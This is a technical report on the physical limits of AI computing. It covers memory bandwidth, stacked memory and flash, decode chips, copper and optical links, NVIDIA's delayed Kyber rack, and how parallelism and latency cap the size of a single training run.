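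The simplest version provided 58.8 terabytes per second, three times Rubin's bandwidth. Adding more dies doubled this to 117.6 terabytes per second but also raised the temperature, from 100.2 to 118.7 °C in a version 5 millimetres tall with copper strips.

The extra bandwidth did little for training. imec simulated training a 32-billion-parameter model on 8, 16 and 32 GPUs. The new memory shortened each step compared with stacked HBM, partly because each GPU could hold a full copy of the model and no longer had to fetch pieces from the others. But the smallest and coolest version was about as fast as the densest one, because arithmetic had become the limit. Extra bandwidth would help decode more. A 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits could generate 840 tokens per second for one user at 58.8 terabytes per second, and 1,680 at twice the bandwidth.

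### Getting by with less bandwidth

Software can reduce the number of bytes read during decode. Storing the weights at 4 bits instead of 8 halves the time needed to read them, though number formats can't shrink much further. Grouped-query attention also shrinks the cache by having several attention heads share one set of cached keys and values. If eight heads share a set, the cache is an eighth of the size, so it takes less time to read and leaves room for more users.

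Batching is harder with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. If every token uses 8 of 256 experts, each expert receives 1/32 of the tokens. Rubin would need a batch of about 14,600 users for each expert to process 456 tokens at once. Operators can assemble such batches by spreading the experts over many GPUs, if the links between the GPUs are fast enough.

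Chip designers can also keep the weights in SRAM, the fast memory on the compute die itself. NVIDIA's Groq 3, a chip for decode, has 500 megabytes of SRAM that delivers 150 terabytes per second, almost eight times Rubin's HBM bandwidth, according to NVIDIA. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq’s LPX to Break Into Inference* lists the chip's 8-bit speed as 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The chip therefore needs only 8 operations per byte, or a batch of four users, to keep its arithmetic units busy.

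The drawback is that each chip holds little data. A 70-gigabyte model needs 140 of these chips, and a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits needs 2,000, or nearly eight racks of 256. Ma and Patterson recall that Groq and Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized chips, both set out to avoid external memory. Language models soon became too large for the chips' SRAM, and both companies had to add ordinary external memory.

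Prefill and decode need such different hardware that operators often run them on separate machines. In September 2025, NVIDIA announced the Rubin CPX, a chip just for prefill. It had 20 × 10¹⁵ dense 4-bit operations per second but only 2 terabytes per second of bandwidth, from a cheaper type of memory. To keep its arithmetic units busy at 4 bits, it would have needed to process 2,500 tokens each time it read the weights, which a long prompt can provide. Patel and colleagues called the chip a "game changer" and expected competitors to redesign their products in response.

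By March 2026, NVIDIA had removed the CPX from its roadmap. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) notes that Groq 3 appeared in its place, and NVIDIA's representatives told ServeTheHome that the company was concentrating on decode. The CPX would have made prefill cheaper, but prefill already used GPUs well. NVIDIA had more to gain in decode, where ServeTheHome describes GPUs as "so-so".

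Ma and Patterson suggest stacking memory on a processor built for decode. imec's hottest designs stack it on a GPU built for training, which is the worst place to keep memory cool. Decode needs little arithmetic, so the logic under the memory can run at a low clock speed and voltage and stay cool. A decode chip with 60 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and a batch of 32 users would need 3.8 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, less than a quarter of Rubin's peak.

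They also recommend high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash memory the way HBM stacks DRAM. One stack could hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as a typical HBM4 stack, and deliver data just as fast. But flash takes far longer to start each read, wears out when a chip writes to it often, and might use up to twice the power. It would suit weights, which don't change during inference, and leave the HBM free for caches.

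Diffusion models could avoid the problem altogether. They generate all their tokens together and then refine them, which takes more arithmetic but doesn't require a separate pass through the weights for every token. Ma and Patterson think this could simplify inference hardware considerably, though the output would have to be as good as that of models that generate one token at a time.

### The energy cost of more bandwidth

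During decode, the rate at which memory supplies data limits a chip's speed, as the second premise requires, but only until the chip's bandwidth improves. The premise fails in training and prefill, because arithmetic speed mostly limits their large matrix multiplications.

The package's power limit may also limit memory bandwidth. The table shows how much power the memory would need if each bit continued to take 3 picojoules.

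| Memory | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory power (W) |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin's HBM4 | 19.2 | 470 |
| Eight HBM4E stacks at 4 TB/s | 32 | 780 |
| Eight stacks at twice that speed | 64 | 1,560 |

The memory in the last row would use almost all the power of a current Rubin package, so manufacturers have to reduce the energy per bit as they add bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth* says that NVIDIA's own version of HBM will also use 15% less power than standard HBM4E. If a single stack achieves both the higher bandwidth and the lower power, its energy per bit will fall by about a third.

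Putting the processor under the memory could save more power. Ma and Patterson estimate that building compute circuits into the base die of an HBM stack would cut the power for moving data by a factor of two to three. At a third of the present energy per bit, moving 58.8 terabytes per second would take about 480 watts, roughly what Rubin's memory uses now for a third of the bandwidth. This looks achievable for decode, which can run on a slow, cool processor, but the heat from a GPU built for training would still have to escape through the memory.

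## Spreading the work over more chips

When Intel could no longer make one core much faster, it put two on a chip, but much desktop software couldn't use the second one. AI companies can likewise add accelerators if a single one stops improving. The third premise of the argument for a wall is that neither adding chips nor any other method would keep computing power growing. How much extra accelerators help depends on how well the work can be divided among them and how much data they have to exchange.

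### How training divides

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, often millions of tokens. The GPUs then calculate the gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each weight, and update the weights. The steps and the model's layers have to run in order, but nearly everything else can run in parallel, so Amdahl's law allows a great many chips to speed up training.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe four ways to divide the work.

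Data parallelism gives each GPU a copy of the model and a share of the batch. The GPUs then add up their gradients so that every copy makes the same update. Each GPU has to receive about two numbers per weight in every step, however many copies there are.

Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices. Each GPU does part of a multiplication, and the GPUs combine their partial results before the next multiplication can start. They do this in every layer, in the forward and backward passes, which creates so much traffic that operators usually keep tensor parallelism within a group of GPUs that share very fast links.

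In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next GPU. Each transfer is only about 10,000 numbers per token, but GPUs late in the pipeline have nothing to do at first. With *N* GPUs and a batch cut into *m* pieces, each GPU is idle for (*N* − 1)/(*N* − 1 + *m*) of the time. For eight GPUs, that is 47% with 8 pieces and 18% with 32. A newer schedule can remove the idle time by postponing calculations that no other GPU needs yet, but with eight GPUs it requires at least 15 pieces.

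Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs. Each token's intermediate results travel to whichever GPU holds the chosen expert. If each token uses one expert, the traffic is about as light as in a pipeline, but it grows when tokens use several. Some GPUs also have to wait if too many tokens go to the same expert.

Large training runs combine these methods because each one can be scaled only so far. Suppose a model with 7 billion weights trains on batches of 4 million tokens. Its H100s reach 40% of their peak speed, and each can receive 50 gigabytes per second from other servers. The table compares the time for arithmetic with the time for exchanging 16-bit gradients between servers.

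| GPUs | Arithmetic per step (s) | Exchange, one copy per GPU (s) | Exchange, each copy split over 8 GPUs (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5.3 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 800 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 8,000 | 0.053 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

With 80 GPUs, the exchange adds almost no time, since most of it can happen during the arithmetic. With 8,000 GPUs and one copy of the model on each, the exchange takes ten times as long as the arithmetic. Splitting each copy over the eight GPUs in a server cuts the exchange to an eighth, though it adds tensor traffic inside the server. A bigger model or batch would give the 8,000 GPUs more arithmetic to do between exchanges.

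### More chips and better chips

AI companies have already relied heavily on adding chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the 16-bit speed of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to early 2025, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year.

The same 2.5-fold yearly growth in speed combines a doubling of power with a 34% gain in efficiency. Multiplying 2.0 by 1.34 gives 2.7, slightly more than 2.5, because the researchers fitted each trend separately. Most of the growth therefore came from using more power, partly through more chips and partly through more power per chip.

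These rates describe systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. The performance of the single fastest system grew more slowly. Summit, the leader in January 2019, had 27,648 V100s and needed 13 megawatts. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 H100s and H200s and needed an estimated 300 megawatts. Colossus had 7.2 times as many chips, each about 8 times as fast, so performance grew 57-fold overall, or 1.9-fold a year. Summit was unusually large for its time, which makes the later growth look slower.

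The next table shows how fast clusters would grow if buyers kept increasing the number of chips 1.6-fold a year while the chips themselves improved more slowly.

| Change in each chip | Speed per chip, yearly growth | Cluster speed, yearly growth | Doubling time | Cluster speed after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend continues | 1.6 | 2.5 | 9 months | 98 times |
| Power stops rising, efficiency still improves | 1.34 | 2.1 | 11 months | 45 times |
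| Speed and efficiency both stop improving | 1 | 1.6 | 18 months | 10 times |

A cap on the power of each chip would therefore slow the growth of cluster performance only a little. Even if chips stopped improving altogether, performance would double every 18 months instead of every 9, a much smaller slowdown than the one in clock speed growth after 2004.

Buyers could try to make up the difference with still more chips, but it would be expensive. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading system of June 2030 will have 2 million chips, do 2 × 10²² operations per second, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. Reaching that speed would take about 20 million H100s. At Colossus's cost and power per chip, they would cost about $700 billion and draw 30 gigawatts.

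The table also assumes that buyers would keep adding chips at the same rate. They might buy fewer if each new chip offered no more computing for the money. But old chips would stay competitive for longer, so a company could add to its stock instead of replacing it.

### Why the chips sit so close together

If heat were the only concern, operators would spread the chips out. Fifteen racks could share the 227 kilowatts of one Vera Rubin rack at about 15 kilowatts each, which air can easily cool. But the GPUs would then be too far apart for copper links.

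Copper is cheap, and a short copper cable needs only the circuits at its two ends. However, a wire weakens fast signals more than slow ones, so its useful length shrinks as the data rate rises. At the speeds NVIDIA uses inside its racks, copper works over a metre or two. The company therefore packs 72 GPUs into one rack, even though this requires liquid cooling and heavy power equipment. NVLink, its own fast link between GPUs, connects them all.

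Optical links reach much farther, but they need a laser, a modulator that turns the electrical signal into light, and a detector that turns it back. These parts add cost and use power. Optical modules that plug into a switch use roughly 15 picojoules per bit, which is 15 watts for each terabit per second. Co-packaged optics are meant to use about 5 picojoules per bit. They put the converters in the same package as the switch chip, so the electrical signal travels only a few millimetres.

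A Rubin GPU can exchange roughly 14 terabits per second in each direction within its rack. At 15 picojoules per bit, optical links carrying that traffic would use 420 watts per GPU, or 30 kilowatts for 72 GPUs. At 5 picojoules, they would use 140 watts per GPU, or 10 kilowatts in total. Good co-packaged optics would therefore let designers spread the GPUs over several racks for a few per cent more power.

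### The Kyber rack

NVIDIA's planned Kyber rack, by contrast, holds 144 GPUs. Its compute trays stand upright in front of a large circuit board called a midplane, with the network switches behind it. Every link between GPUs runs through this board. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026), replacing the board with cables would take more than 20,000 of them.

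The board is hard to make. Trade analyses describe three 26-layer sections pressed into a single 78-layer board of nearly a square metre. The copper traces are no more than 25 micrometres apart, and the signals become unreliable if the traces' electrical impedance varies by more than 5%.

In July 2026, the analyst firm SemiAnalysis reported that problems with the midplane had delayed Kyber by more than a year, to 2028. It also said NVIDIA had dropped a stopgap that joined two existing racks back to back, because its largest customers did not want to run two racks as one machine. A third design connects eight racks through co-packaged optics, but SemiAnalysis expected it to arrive late or in small numbers. The firm did not expect an optical NVLink switch to be fully ready for production until Feynman, the generation after Rubin.

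NVIDIA replied, "Our roadmap is intact," which Tom's Hardware pointed out could mean either the original roadmap or one that NVIDIA had already changed. *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) reports that the company denied the delay. A week later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin machines but did not address the Kyber report, according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026).

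In October, NVIDIA gave key parts of its 72-GPU rack design to the Open Compute Project, which shares hardware designs across the industry. In *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs*, Dotson (2026) quotes NVIDIA's Joe DeLaere as saying that the real bottleneck is how fast the world can build and install such systems. In November, Shilov (2026) reported Vera Rubin's first-quarter sales in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

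If SemiAnalysis is right, trouble manufacturing a circuit board, rather than heat or power, is delaying Kyber and would keep NVIDIA's copper-linked groups at 72 GPUs through 2027. Buyers could still install as many of the existing racks as they wanted. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) cites suppliers in Taiwan who expected little effect on NVIDIA's chip roadmap or on server supply chains.

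### How large can one training run get?

A cluster can keep growing after its chips have started to spend much of their time waiting for each other. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated when this would happen in a single training run. They assumed that:

- the run lasts three months
- the GPUs sit in servers of eight, with NVLink inside each server and InfiniBand, a slower supercomputer network, between servers
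- the model trains on 20 tokens per weight
- a batch contains about 4 million tokens and grows only with the sixth root of the total computation
- no GPU ever fails.

The last assumption is generous. If each GPU failed once in five years, a cluster of a million would lose one every two and a half minutes. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think operators could probably manage this failure rate.

The table gives the number of operations at which GPUs would drop below 80% of the speed one GPU can sustain alone. Dense models use all their weights for every token, and the sparse models are mixture-of-experts models.

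| Hardware | Dense model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, all delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| H100, both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

The H100 has a lower threshold than the A100 because its arithmetic sped up about threefold while the network between servers only doubled in speed.

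Training runs past the threshold are possible but less efficient. When network bandwidth is the limit, doubling the number of GPUs makes training about 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast, so the same run uses more total GPU time. The added cost therefore limits how many GPUs a run can use.

Latency sets a firmer limit, called the latency wall. Latency is the minimum time a message or calculation takes, however small it is. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, and they allowed 9 microseconds for each multiplication with its communication. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs 400 multiplications in sequence for each step, two per block in each direction, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

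Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion such steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the model could train on 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which is the right amount for 440 trillion weights. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the largest possible run is 6 × 4.4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.8 × 10¹⁵, or about 2 × 10³¹ operations, no matter how many GPUs are added.

This limit also depends heavily on the assumptions. Doubling the batch size or halving the latency would quadruple it. A bigger batch helps only up to a point, because the gradient eventually becomes so precise that more tokens barely improve it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that a thousandfold larger run could use a batch about three times as big. Research by the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests a factor of about ten, which would move the H100's 80% threshold from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ operations. Erdil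 and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic, but the difference shows that the threshold is very uncertain.

The largest known training run in 2024 used about 10²⁶ operations, and the largest runs were growing 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run of late 2026 would use around 2 × 10²⁷ operations, a tenth of the H100 threshold, and runs would pass the threshold in 2028. An estimate based on available hardware is similar. A gigawatt site with 400,000 Rubin GPUs, running at 40% of their 16-bit peak for three months, would perform 5 × 10²⁷ operations. If the site could use 8-bit arithmetic throughout, also at 40% of peak, it would perform 2 × 10²⁸.

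But Rubin's threshold should be much higher than the H100's, because NVLink now connects 72 GPUs instead of eight. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula, the bandwidth threshold rises with the square of the group's size if its memory and outside network grow in proportion. A group nine times as large would raise the threshold 81-fold, to about 1.6 × 10³⁰ operations. Doubling that group, as Kyber would, should help less, because latency starts to reduce efficiency at around 3 × 10³⁰ operations.

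Money may run out before any of these limits apply. At the 2024 rental price of $3.50 an hour for an H100, a run of 10³⁰ operations would cost over a trillion dollars.

Spreading one training run over several sites adds more latency. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, which is longer than the minimum time for a training step in the latency calculation. Tensor parallelism would be too slow over that distance because it requires an exchange after almost every matrix multiplication. Data parallelism is more practical because the sites exchange gradients only once per step, and steps in current runs take far longer than a few milliseconds.

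### Work that needs little communication

Much of what AI companies do with their chips doesn't require one huge, tightly connected cluster. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. Companies can use the remaining capacity for experiments, smaller models and customers' requests, which they can run separately.

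Inference is especially easy to divide between users. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights fits on one Rubin GPU, so an operator can serve more people by running copies on more GPUs. Larger models need several GPUs per copy, sometimes a whole rack, but the copies don't have to communicate with each other.

AI agents that work on separate tasks can also run in different buildings or countries and share their results over an ordinary internet connection, because they produce little data. An agent that writes 100 tokens per second produces about 400 bytes of text per second. A GPU in the training example received up to 50 gigabytes per second, over a hundred million times as much. Adding chips lets a company run more agents, but it doesn't make any one agent faster, and a task whose parts depend on each other still has to wait for the slowest part.
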